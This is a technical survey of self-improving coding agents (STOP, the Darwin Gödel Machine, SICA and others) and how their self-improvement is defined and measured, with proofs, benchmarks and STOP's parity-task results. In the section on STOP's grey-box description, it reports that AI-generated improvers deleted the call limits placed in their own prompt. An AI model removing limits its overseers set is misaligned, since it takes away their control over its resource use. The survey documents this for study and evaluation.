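# How self-improving coding agents define and measure their own improvement

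## What these agents change, and what "improvement" could mean

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and repair software, including its own source code. Research groups have published several such systems since 2023. Each run starts from a simple hand-written agent, called the seed agent. The system produces variants of it, scores them, and builds further variants from some of them. The researchers then compare a late variant with the seed agent and report the difference in score as self-improvement. The meaning of that difference depends on what the score measures, which is usually success at ordinary programming tasks. Success at those tasks is not obviously the same as success at improving agents.

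A coding agent has two parts, a language model and a scaffold. The model takes in text and puts out text, and cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The scaffold is ordinary program code that gives the model prompts and tools and sets the order of work. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at step *t* as a pair, $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. An agent could improve through either, but the systems discussed here keep the model's weights frozen and rewrite only the scaffold. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, and declined to call it full recursive self-improvement because the model itself did not change. Scaffold edits are quick to make and easy to undo, and a person can read them as code.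 Keeping the model fixed also means that a better model cannot explain a rise in the agent's score.

The agent's own code also has to be distinguished from the code it writes for others. An agent that repairs a failing patch changes a solution rather than itself, as does a system that searches for faster algorithms. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as self-evolution only if it alters a reusable component of the agent, comes from the agent's own coding experience, and is used in later work. The paper also asks for a comparison with the earlier agent to show that the change helped, which is the hardest of these requirements to meet.

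### One change, followed through

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, DGM, whose seed agent has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views, creates and edits files, but its edit command can only overwrite a whole file. To correct one line in a 2,000-line file with this command, the model has to write out the other 1,999 lines again, and any copying mistake becomes a new bug. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system, SICA, that started with the same limitation. In both projects the agents later wrote themselves better editors, and the DGM paper includes enough of the code to follow one such change from start to finish.

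DGM first picks a parent from its archive of earlier variants, with odds that favour high scorers with few offspring. It then sends a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's source code, along with the log of a task the parent failed, the patch it produced, the tests the patch had to pass, and the test results. o1 is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, rather than anything specific to a particular project, and to write it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request developers file about a piece of software. One proposal was for an editor that could insert, delete or replace individual lines without overwriting the rest of the file.

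The parent now receives this request like any other programming job, except that the software to be changed is its own. It has to make the change with the old editor. In this case it wrote a tool that accepts an action, a line number and the new content, along with some tests for it. Another agent in the same run met the same need with a command that replaces an exact stretch of text if that text occurs only once in the file. Both designs sound sensible, and it isn't possible to tell from the code which one a given model will handle better, so DGM has to try them out. The new variant attempts ten benchmark tasks to check that it still works, then a larger set if it passes. Its score is the share of tasks it solves.

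The last decision is whether to keep or discard the new version. DGM keeps any variant that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent, because a mediocre variant may later lead to a better one. STOP carries forward whatever program its current version returns, while SICA stores every version and has the best one so far write the next.

In DGM, "self-improvement" covers only the agent's own codebase. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, the step in which o1 diagnoses failures, or the tasks.

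### Proof and measurement

The "Gödel Machine" in DGM's name refers to a theoretical design with a far stricter rule for accepting changes. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, on one condition: it must first prove that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts out with axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function, which gives a number to how well things go. A typical choice is the total reward it can expect between the present step *t* and the end of its life at step *T*:

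$$u = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expectation over the ways the environment might behave, given the present state of the machine and its surroundings. A search routine generates pairs of candidate rewrites and attempted proofs until it finds a valid proof that carrying out the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine runs the rewrite only after the search finds this proof.

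This comparison takes later improvements into account, because leaving the code as it is also leaves the search routine running, and that routine might find something better later. The machine therefore switches only when it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite it accepts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, resources and initial search method.

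The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Some are unprovable in principle, since any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Others have proofs too long for the machine's time and memory. Proving that the line editor helps, for example, would require axioms from which to derive how a large language model will behave when its tool description changes, on programming tasks that nobody has yet specified. No one has such axioms. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a tool for running tests. An agent should benefit from having one, but a tool tuned to one set-up may confuse the agent in another. DGM and its relatives therefore test changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof.

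Replacing proof with benchmark tests gives up certainty and also a single measure of improvement. Schmidhuber's utility covers the machine's entire future, and as Ren and colleagues note, the proof has to account for all the self-modifications that could follow. The utility therefore includes the tasks the machine will solve, the quality of its later rewrites, and whatever those rewrites lead to. A benchmark score covers only the tasks that one variant attempted on one occasion. Without the proof, task performance, the quality of later rewrites, and their effects need separate measurements, which can disagree.

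### Three meanings of one word

"Improvement" can mean that an agent solves more tasks (task skill), or that it gets better at modifying agents, so that when given a program like itself, it returns a better one (modifying skill). It can also refer to how good the agent's best descendant eventually becomes after many rounds of changes by many different variants.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and agent B solves 25. Most of A's direct offspring are broken and the rest solve about 28, while B's offspring reach 32. B is the worse solver but, judging by these results, the better modifier. Now suppose B's offspring are poor at editing code, so the line never gets past 32, while one of A's weak offspring has a descendant ten rounds later that solves 40. A was then the better ancestor, despite being the worse modifier. These figures are invented, but nothing in the cycle rules out such a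 case.

Task skill is the easiest of these to measure, since one only has to run the agent. Measuring modifying skill requires giving two modifiers the same starting program and comparing the programs they produce, which *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls a same-start comparison. The modifiers also need the same budget, or the one that tries more often will look like the better modifier. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the gain against the number of evaluations, the amount of text processed and the computing time. The quality of eventual descendants is even harder to measure, because someone must first produce and test them.

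Several systems use task skill as their guide and infer from it how well an agent can improve itself. For DGM, the argument is that modifying the agent means editing a codebase, which is also what the benchmark tests. An agent that scores higher is therefore a better programmer, and a better programmer will be better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption of their work. Zelikman and colleagues are more tentative about STOP. Their intuition is that a program good at improving solutions to other tasks is also more likely to be good at improving itself, but they concede that this may not hold in any single run.

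The argument depends on the tasks being programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the DGM work, gives the example of an agent scored on its poetry. Better poems would not be evidence that the agent had become better at editing its own source code.

Within programming the argument is stronger, but it applies to only part of self-modification. Modifying an agent well involves working out why it failed, deciding what to change, and making the change. DGM's agents do only the last step, which closely matches one of the benchmarks by design, since both the proposed change and the benchmark's tasks are given to the agents as GitHub issues. The model o1 does the first two steps, using a prompt that people wrote, so those steps don't improve however well the agents learn to program. The Hyperagents paper calls this a bottleneck, and its system,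 DGM-Hyperagents, is meant to remove it by combining the part that solves tasks (the task agent) and the part that modifies agents (the meta agent) in a single program that can edit all of itself.

Even for the implementing part, a score can rise without the agent getting better at changing its own code. In one DGM experiment, the first 60 tasks used to score variants come from just two software projects, Django and Sphinx. A helper tailored to Django's conventions could raise the score without helping an agent work on its own code. The instruction to o1 to propose nothing project-specific guards against this, but o1 may not always follow it.

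In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier systems favour agents with high benchmark scores, assuming that these are also the most promising to modify further. They dispute this assumption. Their system, HGM, instead selects agents to modify using an estimate of clade metaproductivity (CMP), the expected quality of the best agent among a given agent and its descendants.

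### The tasks behind the scores

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a set procedure for scoring the answers. In a self-modification run, it matters which tasks the system has already used. The system uses its scores on selection tasks to decide which variants to keep, expand or finally return. Held-out tasks play no part in generating or selecting variants.

The distinction matters because when 80 variants are tried on the same 50 tasks, the winner's score will tend to overstate its ability. Some of the excess is luck, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some may come from changes that happen to suit those 50 tasks. Testing the winner on new tasks removes both advantages.

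Once o1 has read a task's log and tests, that task is no longer held out, even if its score was never used, because it has helped to shape a variant. Hiding a task from the agent is also not enough to make it held out. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a recent system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The agent cannot see the evaluation tasks, but their results determine which rewrites are kept, so they are selection tasks. If the search has used part of a benchmark, a score on the full benchmark mixes selection and held-out tasks.

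SWE-bench Verified is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this work. It consists of problems that people reported in public Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and the report, and has to fix the problem, which may require editing several files. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the agent never sees. "Verified" means that people filtered the tasks, aiming to keep only solvable ones. DGM and SICA both used subsets of the benchmark because running all of it for every variant is expensive.

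Polyglot consists of shorter exercises, such as "bowling", "poker" and "pig-latin", in six languages: C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file, so they involve less searching through other people's code than SWE-bench Verified and more plain programming. Paul Gauthier published the benchmark and uses it mainly to evaluate Aider, his own coding agent. On his public leaderboard, agents can see the test results once and try again. The DGM experiments allowed only one attempt, without showing the agent the results, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

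The table lists what five of these systems edit and what they score. STOP's improver is a program that takes a task and a solution and returns a better solution. Its score, the meta-utility, is the average utility of the solutions it produces. Improvement@k (imp@k), from the Hyperagents paper, is the gain in test score achieved by the best agent that a fixed modifying agent produces within *k* attempts.

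| System | Date | Authors | What the system edits | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | October 2023 | Zelikman and colleagues | The improver | Meta-utility |
| SICA | April 2025 | Robeyns and colleagues | The agent's whole Python codebase | Benchmark results, cost and running time |
| DGM | May 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | The agent's own Python codebase | Share of coding tasks solved |
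| HGM | October 2025 | Wang and colleagues | The agent's own codebase | Coding-task results pooled over an agent's descendants, as an estimate of CMP |
| DGM-Hyperagents | March 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Task agent and meta agent, as one program | Task results in coding and other domains; separately, imp@k |

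## Theory: the meta-utility of the Self-Taught Optimizer

STOP is the oldest system in the table and has the simplest score. Zelikman and colleagues define that score exactly and prove a bound on its error. The bound is very weak at the scale of their experiments, and it concerns skill at ordinary tasks, whereas STOP is meant to produce programs that improve themselves.

### Tasks, improvers and scores

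STOP treats every program as a string of characters. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of available characters and $L$ the language model, whose replies are partly random. A utility $u$ consists of a function that scores any solution with a number and a written description of that function, which may be its source code. A task is a pair $(u, s)$, where $s$ is a starting solution. For example, $s$ might be a slow sorting program, and $u$ might measure the share of random lists that a program sorts within a time limit.

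An improver $I$ takes a utility, a solution and the language model, and returns a new solution $s' = I(u, s, L)$, ideally one with a much higher utility than $s$. Its quality is its average result over all the tasks it might meet. If those tasks follow a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, this is the expected utility:

$$\bar{u}(I) = E_{(u,s)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[u(I(u,s,L))\big]$$

Nobody can run an improver on every possible task, so STOP averages over a collection $D$ of $n$ tasks that it has in hand. This average is the meta-utility:

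$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L))$$

Both formulas use the utility of the output solution without subtracting that of the starting solution. An improver that returns $s$ unchanged therefore still scores the average utility of the starting solutions.

### The algorithm, line by line

```
input: seed improver I_0, language model L, rounds T, tasks D

for t = 1 to T:
    I_t = I_{t-1}(û, I_{t-1}, L)
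return I_T

function û(I):
    total = 0
    for each task (u, s) in D:
        s' = I(u, s, L)
        total = total + u(s')
    return total / |D|
```

The people running STOP supply the four inputs, including the seed improver $I_0$. This short program prompts the language model with the current solution and the description of the utility, asks for a better version, collects a batch of replies, scores each one and returns the best. It compares the replies only with each other, so if all of them are worse than the starting solution, it returns a worse solution.

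STOP improves its improver with the update $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$, which runs $I_{t-1}$ on its own source code with the meta-utility $\hat{u}$ as the utility. Improving the improver is thus one more task, the pair $(\hat{u}, I_{t-1})$. In the first round, the seed improver puts its own source code into the prompt, and the reply with the highest meta-utility becomes $I_1$. In the second round, $I_1$ tries to improve its own code by whatever method it now contains. After $T$ rounds, STOP returns the latest improver, even if an earlier one scored higher.

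The function at the bottom computes the meta-utility. It accounts for most of the computation because scoring one candidate means running it on every task. The settings in the paper's sample description allow 37 calls to $\hat{u}$ in a round. Each call runs five tests, and in each test the candidate can send the language model up to six requests for six replies each, so one round can require up to 6,660 replies. Zelikman and colleagues treat this computation as a one-time step, justified by using the finished improver on many later tasks.

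### The grey-box description

The prompt for improving an improver contains a description of $\hat{u}$ but not the tasks in $D$. The description is a short Python function that runs the candidate several times and returns the average utility. It also states the limits on calls, and refers to the task only as some downstream utility function. Zelikman and colleagues call this a "grey-box" description because it shows how the score is calculated but not what the tasks are.

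The same description fits $\bar{u}$, which is also an average over tasks, so the language model has to write an improver for tasks in general. If the prompt included the tasks, the model could write an improver that recognises the sorting task, for example, and returns a fast sort stored in its own code. That improver would have an excellent meta-utility but would be useless for tasks that weren't in the prompt.

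The tasks in $D$ are still selection tasks, since each candidate runs on them and the seed improver keeps the one that does best.

The description uses source code because a plain English version led to fewer non-trivial improvements. When the limits on calls were part of the seed improver's own prompt, later versions of the improver deleted them, so Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description, which the improver cannot edit.

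### Lemma 1: how far can the average be off?

The search looks for a high $\hat{u}$, while the goal is a high $\bar{u}$. Lemma 1 in the paper's appendix limits the gap between them. It assumes that the $n$ tasks are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that no improver is longer than $l$ characters. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such improver satisfies

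$$|\hat{u}(I) - \bar{u}(I)| < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The proof starts with a single improver, fixed before anyone looks at the tasks. Its scores on the tasks are $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, with average $\hat{u}(I)$ and expectation $\bar{u}(I)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of this kind strays far from its expectation:

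$$\Pr\big(|\hat{u}(I)-\bar{u}(I)|\ge\varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2\delta^2}{|\Sigma|^{2l}}$$

The equality on the right comes from substituting the lemma's value of $\varepsilon$.

A search, however, chooses its improver after seeing the scores, so the bound has to hold for all improvers at once. There are fewer than $|\Sigma|^{l+1}$ strings of length $l$ or less. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them strays is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

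$$|\Sigma|^{l+1}\cdot\frac{2\delta^2}{|\Sigma|^{2l}} = \frac{2\delta^2}{|\Sigma|^{l-1}} \le \delta^2 \le \delta$$

The first inequality holds because $|\Sigma|$ and $l$ are both at least 2.

The middle line of the printed proof contains an error in both the first and later versions of the paper. It reads $2|\Sigma|^{2l}/\delta$, but the fraction should be inverted and $\delta$ should be squared. As printed, the line bounds a probability by a very large number, and the inequality that follows is false. The lemma holds with some slack once the fraction is corrected.

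The bound covers every improver at once, so it holds however the search chooses among them. If the search picks the improver with the highest $\hat{u}$, that improver's true value is at most $\varepsilon$ below its score. The best improver's true value is at most $\varepsilon$ above its own score, so the chosen improver is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best.

### The numbers

Take an improver of 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 128 symbols, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 5$. Then $l\ln|\Sigma|$ is about 9,704 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ about 3, so

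$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{9{,}704 + 3}{5}} \approx 44$$

Utilities range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 44 on the gap is no restriction. The bound is uninformative unless there are more than about 9,700 tasks, and reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 takes about 970,000. Even then, the chosen improver might be 0.2 worse than the best one.

STOP's main experiment used five copies of a single task. Formally, the distribution then contains only that task, and averaging over the copies just smooths out the randomness in the language model's replies.

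Almost all of the 970,000 comes from having to cover every possible program. For one finished improver, tested on tasks that played no part in producing it, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 185 tasks. The smaller number is a strong practical argument for held-out tasks.

A more careful count also helps. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study AI agents that develop machine-learning models by repeatedly consulting the same validation data. They use the same two steps, but count only the outputs that the process could have produced. If there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ of these, the bound is

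$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With all 2,000-character strings included, this bound is about 31 for STOP instead of 44, which is not a useful improvement. The bound becomes useful when the process gets little information from the data. In one set-up, the agent learned only whether each submission beat its previous best. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the agent could have seen about 14 million different feedback records by the last improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound was 4.7 percentage points.

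This kind of counting suits STOP's first round because the seed improver's prompt does not contain the tasks. The candidates would be the same whatever the tasks were, and the tasks only decide which candidate wins. With 36 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires about 360 tasks. If every later improver also returned the best of one batch of 36, four rounds could end in about 1.7 million different programs, and around 900 tasks would be enough for the same $\varepsilon$. The grey-box description therefore protects against overfitting far better than Lemma 1 suggests. Five tasks are still too few ($\varepsilon \approx 0.85$ for the first round alone), and the number of possible programs grows once an improver uses the scores to guide its search, as some of STOP's improvers did.

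Another approach is to treat some strings as more likely than others. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) does this for prompts, using a language model to assign each one a probability $p$. The length term then becomes $\ln(1/p)$, which is much smaller for ordinary text than for gibberish. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative probabilities to get meaningful bounds from small samples. The same idea ought to help with improvers, since most programs that a language model writes look like ordinary code. However, Bertran and colleagues regard the choice of probabilities for an agent's strategies as an open problem.

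Length still matters to some extent. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a prompt whose length is comparable to the number of examples can do well on those examples without doing well in general. The improver with a stored sorting program has the same problem in code, and a longer program can store more answers.

### What the lemma leaves out

The length limit is also harder to guarantee in a system that rewrites itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantees if and only if the capacity of everything it could turn into has a fixed limit. Capacity here measures how varied a set of data the learner's possible predictors can fit. A fixed maximum program length provides such a limit. In STOP, the seed improver cannot produce a program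 longer than one reply from the language model, but a later improver can join several replies. The limit on running time still caps the length, but at a much higher value.

Lemma 1 applies only to new tasks from the same distribution. If $D$ contains sorting problems, the lemma does not cover scheduling problems, or sorting problems from another source. It also assumes a fixed language model $L$, so it does not cover running the same improver with a different model. Only experiments can show whether an improver transfers to other task distributions or models.

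The paper also discusses scoring each call on a fresh random task instead of reusing $D$. This score is correct on average for any given improver, and $n$ tasks are enough for $n$ calls. A round with 37 evaluations of five tests each would use 185 tasks. But candidates would be scored on different tasks, so some would win because their tasks were easier.

The lemma still shows that if improvers become twice as long, keeping the same guarantee takes about twice as many tasks. It also justifies optimising $\hat{u}$ to raise $\bar{u}$, provided that $D$ is large enough. In STOP's experiments $D$ was too small, so any evidence that the gains generalise has to come from the test results.

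### Scoring an improver by the improvers it makes

Even a perfect estimate of $\bar{u}$ would measure an improver's results on ordinary tasks, whereas STOP's main loop depends on its modifying skill.

The obvious remedy is to score an improver by the quality of the improvers it produces, but those improvers need a score too. If that score is $\hat{u}$, the measure extends only one generation further. If it is again the quality of the improvers they produce, the definition is circular. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and propose a way to address it in their appendix.

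They switch there from improvers to maximizers. A maximizer $M$ takes a utility and returns a solution, without needing one to start from. The difference is minor, since the utility's description can carry a starting solution. Let $\tilde{u}(M)$ be the average utility of the solutions that $M$ finds for a set of ordinary tasks. Now toss a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$. On heads, score $M$ on ordinary tasks and stop. On tails, ask $M$ for a better maximizer, and repeat the procedure with the program it returns. As a formula:

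$$u^\lambda(M) = \begin{cases}\tilde{u}(M) & \text{with probability } \lambda\\ u^\lambda\big(M(u^\lambda)\big) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda\end{cases}$$

The definition is recursive, but every sequence of tails eventually ends in heads, so each score is ultimately based on ordinary tasks. The original maximizer gets weight $\lambda$, the one it produces gets $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and the one $k$ generations later gets $\lambda(1-\lambda)^k$. The expected number of maximizer runs is $1/\lambda$, including the final run on ordinary tasks.

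The table shows this calculation for two invented maximizers with $\lambda = 0.5$. A is better at ordinary tasks but produces poor successors, while B's successors improve.

| Generation $k$ | Weight | Score in A's line | Score in B's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original) | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 and later | 0.125 in total | 0.50 | 0.80 |
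| Weighted average | | 0.625 | 0.6875 |

A scores higher than B on ordinary tasks alone, 0.70 to 0.60, but B scores higher under $u^\lambda$. With the same scores and $\lambda = 0.9$, A is ahead again, by about 0.69 to 0.62. The formula removes the circularity, but someone still has to decide how much later generations should count, because the theory doesn't determine it.

STOP's experiments used $\hat{u}$, not $u^\lambda$. Zelikman and colleagues remark that a score that also covers self-improvement takes more compute to evaluate. In a rough calculation with $\lambda = 0.5$, scoring one maximizer requires on average one further search for a better maximizer. If that search scores 36 candidates by $u^\lambda$, each of them requires another search on average, with 36 more candidates, and so on. The expected compute grows without limit unless a time limit stops it. To keep it finite, $\lambda$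 would have to be above 36/37, or about 0.973, which puts over 97% of the weight back on ordinary tasks.

Self-improvement can reach a fixed point, where a maximizer used to find a better maximizer returns itself ($M = M(u^\lambda)$), without producing the best possible program. For example, a program that ignores its input and always prints its own source code is a fixed point, but it is useless. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a fixed point could equally be a minimizer, a program that looks for the worst solution. When used to find a better maximizer, it would look for the worst one and could well return itself. Only the choice of seed and the convention that a crashed program scores zero push the process towards good programs.

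The later Huxley-Gödel Machine avoids the nested searches by estimating CMP from the test results of descendants that already exist.

### Is the stand-in good enough?

Zelikman and colleagues give two intuitive reasons to expect $\hat{u}$ to work anyway. First, they expect an improver that is good at improving other solutions to also be good at improving itself, since both tasks need a good scaffold. Second, choosing improvers by a single round of improvement may also lead to better results over many rounds.

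The idea of a generally good scaffold is somewhat plausible, because an improver is itself a program, and methods such as keeping the three best attempts so far do not depend on what the program is for. But an improver differs from ordinary solutions in its length and in how much computation it takes to score, so a method can work for one and fail on the other. This happened when the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Some of GPT-3.5's improvers randomly altered each line of a program with a low probability, which usually left a short solution intact but was more likely to damage the improver's own code because it had more lines.

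A rising score does not show that the improver has become better at improving programs, because each round changes both the program doing the improving and the program being improved. Comparing $I_0(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$ with $I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$ on equal budgets would show whether it has, because both improvers start from the same program. If the later improver does not produce better results, the gains come from repeated editing, not from better editing. The paper compares STOP with two simpler ways of using the language model, but does not make this comparison.

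The inference from one round of improvement to many looks weaker. It has some support, because an improver can run several rounds internally within its budget, so a "single round" may already include a good deal of repeated work. But GPT-3.5 produced a clear counterexample. When most of its proposed changes did harm, an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could have the highest meta-utility, since it kept the starting solutions' scores while other improvers lowered them. It then returned its own code unchanged in the next round, and improvement stopped.

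STOP cannot recover from such a choice because it carries only one improver forward. The average score rose over the rounds with GPT-4 and fell with two weaker models, so whether $\hat{u}$ is an adequate guide seems to depend on how often the language model makes good proposals.

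## Controlled runs: the Self-Taught Optimizer on a small algorithmic task

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP in 2023 with an early version of GPT-4 and with GPT-3.5. A later version of the paper added Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights. Much stronger models have long since replaced all three. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 newer than those tested. The scores are of historical interest only, but how the loop succeeded and failed is still relevant to later systems.

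### Learning parity with noise

The experiment uses a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks out some positions in a string of bits. A string's label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The solver sees some labelled strings, but not the rule, and has to label new ones.

Suppose the strings have four bits and the rule uses positions 1 and 3. Four examples are then enough to work it out:

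| String | Label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | Position 1 counts |
| 0100 | 0 | Position 2 does not count |
| 1010 | 0 | Position 3 counts, because it cancels out position 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | Position 4 does not count, because position 3 already explains the label |

The new string 1100 has a single 1 in the positions that count, so its label is 1. This reasoning is equivalent to solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly.

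With noise, some labels are wrong. If 0100 were wrongly labeled 1, the solver would infer that position 2 counts, and that position 4 must also count to explain the last row. It would then conclude that all four positions count and label 1100 as 0.

With more examples, a solver can look for the rule that fits most of the labels. But the number of possible rules doubles with every extra bit, and computer scientists generally assume that no fast method exists for long strings. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a hardness proof on this assumption.

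STOP's puzzles are much easier because their strings have only 10 bits, which allows just 1,024 possible rules. Each puzzle gives 100 labelled examples, about 5% of them wrong. The true rule fits about 95 examples, while a wrong rule typically fits about 50. A program could try every rule with about 100,000 simple checks and would then label nearly all new strings correctly. Random guessing gets 50% right, so useful scores range from 50% to nearly 100%.

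### The set-up

Zelikman and colleagues wanted a task that was difficult but quick to score, and obscure enough to have few ready-made solutions online. They chose settings that let the seed improver make some progress without immediately reaching a perfect score. They avoided standard coding benchmarks for two reasons. A single problem gives a very noisy score because a program either solves it or fails, and running a whole benchmark for every candidate would have cost too much.

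A solution is a program that labels strings. Its utility is its average accuracy on 20 independent puzzles, each with its own hidden rule and 20 strings to label. A program that takes too long scores zero. The starting solution uses a simple form of random sampling. An improver rewrites this solution, and the improver's meta-utility is the average result over five identical copies of the task.

Averaging over the copies removes only part of the randomness in GPT-4's replies. If an improver's results have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of five has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5 points. If a search then picked the highest scorer from 36 equally good improvers, the winner's score would still be about 9 points too high on average.

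The researchers therefore tested the resulting improvers on 50 puzzles that were not used in the run. This removes the selection bias in the winner's score, but the new puzzles and the five copies still cover only one kind of task.

### Results with GPT-4

With GPT-4, the seed improver produced programs that labelled about 61% of new strings correctly. The researchers did five independent runs, each using about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round. Mean test accuracy rose over the first three rounds. The paper shows the later means on a graph but does not give the numbers.

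Zelikman and colleagues note that an individual run can still get worse from one round to the next, partly because the scores are noisy. Its final result can therefore be worse than its best.

A later version of the paper added two baselines, each run ten times. One, labelled chain-of-thought, asks GPT-4 for a single improved solution and returns it without testing it. It scored 57.7% ± 3.0% on the attempts that worked. With errors included, it scored 49.6% ± 3.5%, which is no better than guessing. If errors counted as zero, the two scores imply that about one attempt in seven failed.

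The other baseline is a greedy loop that requests as many solutions as the limits allow, keeps the best, and repeats from that solution until its budget runs out. It scored 64.2% ± 0.9%, about three points above the seed improver.

The greedy loop is the fairer comparison for STOP because a programmer can write one in a few lines, without using thousands of model calls to find a better improver. If STOP's improvers did no better than 64.2%, ordinary repetition could explain the whole gain. The same doubt applies to later work, since *Dalek* (2026) cites evidence that, on equal budgets, automatically evolved scaffolds do not consistently beat simpler ways of using extra computation.

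### An improver after ten rounds

The paper prints the code of one improver from the tenth round. The first change made it adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's replies are, as its budget ran down. The second made it stop early when progress stalled and vary the number of replies it requested. In the seventh round it began to alternate between safer and more exploratory requests, and in the eighth it began to track which kind produced more improvements. Zelikman and colleagues found that, across their runs, later changes tended to be smaller and less creative than earlier ones.

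The finished program keeps its three best solutions but doesn't build on them, so it is much simpler than its code suggests. It writes its prompt only once, before the search begins, so every request shows GPT-4 the original solution. The list of three affects how many replies the program requests and which ones it keeps. In effect, the program sends the same prompt many times at different temperatures and returns the best solution. This improves on the seed improver, which requests one batch and can return a solution worse than the one it was given.

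The program also crashes if its first attempts produce no improvements, because it divides by the number found so far. This fault will rarely affect the score if most early replies beat the starting solution, as they may well do on the parity task. On a task where early improvements are rare, it could make the improver useless, and testing on more copies of the parity task would not reveal this.

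### Why weaker models made it worse

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 in 25 runs. The seed improver did slightly better with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, at 65% against 61%. They attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious solutions, which ran out of time more often. One such solution trained a neural network for a thousand passes through the data.

However, GPT-3.5's mean score fell over successive rounds, and only three of its 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Even those gains may have been due to chance. If the ±0.9% for the greedy loop is a standard error, its single runs had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If GPT-3.5's runs varied as much, about one in seven unchanged improvers would appear to gain at least three points.

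Mixtral's mean also fell, though more gradually. The model was poor at improving the parity solutions, but most of its changes to the improver were small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or storing earlier results.

GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or contained mistakes. A run can lose ground if it selects an improver that returns its input unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the starting solution scores 50% and the seed improver raises it to 65%. GPT-3.5 proposes three new improvers. Two damage the solutions they receive and score 40% and 45%, while the third returns them unchanged and scores 50%. The third replaces the seed improver because the seed's 65% is not included in the comparison, and the run is then stuck at 50%, 15 points below the seed improver's score.

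The meta-utility ranked the three candidates correctly. The problem was that STOP had to accept one of them.

An obvious remedy is to keep the old improver unless a new one scores higher. This would have prevented the loss in the example, but with noisy scores a worse program can still win by luck. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse rules for accepting changes in loops that rewrite prompts, answers or other text. They prove that the true average does not fall if each accepted change beats the current version by more than the measurement error. For a single type of task, with $n$ fresh tests of both versions and a failure probability of $\delta$ per decision, the error is at most

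$$\nu = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $n = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\nu$ is about 1.2. Scores run from 0 to 1, so no new improver could pass. Reducing $\nu$ to 0.1 would take about 740 tests. The formula assumes the worst case, so fewer tests would be enough if the results varied less.

Even an accurate score may not predict what happens after the next change. *Third Eye* (2026) studied repeated updates in 32 runs with two small open models. At first, the selected updates produced an average gain of only 0.016 percentage points. After another round, the average was a loss of 1.76 points, with most of the decline coming from Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment shows the same risk in choosing a change by its immediate result, although it did not involve STOP.

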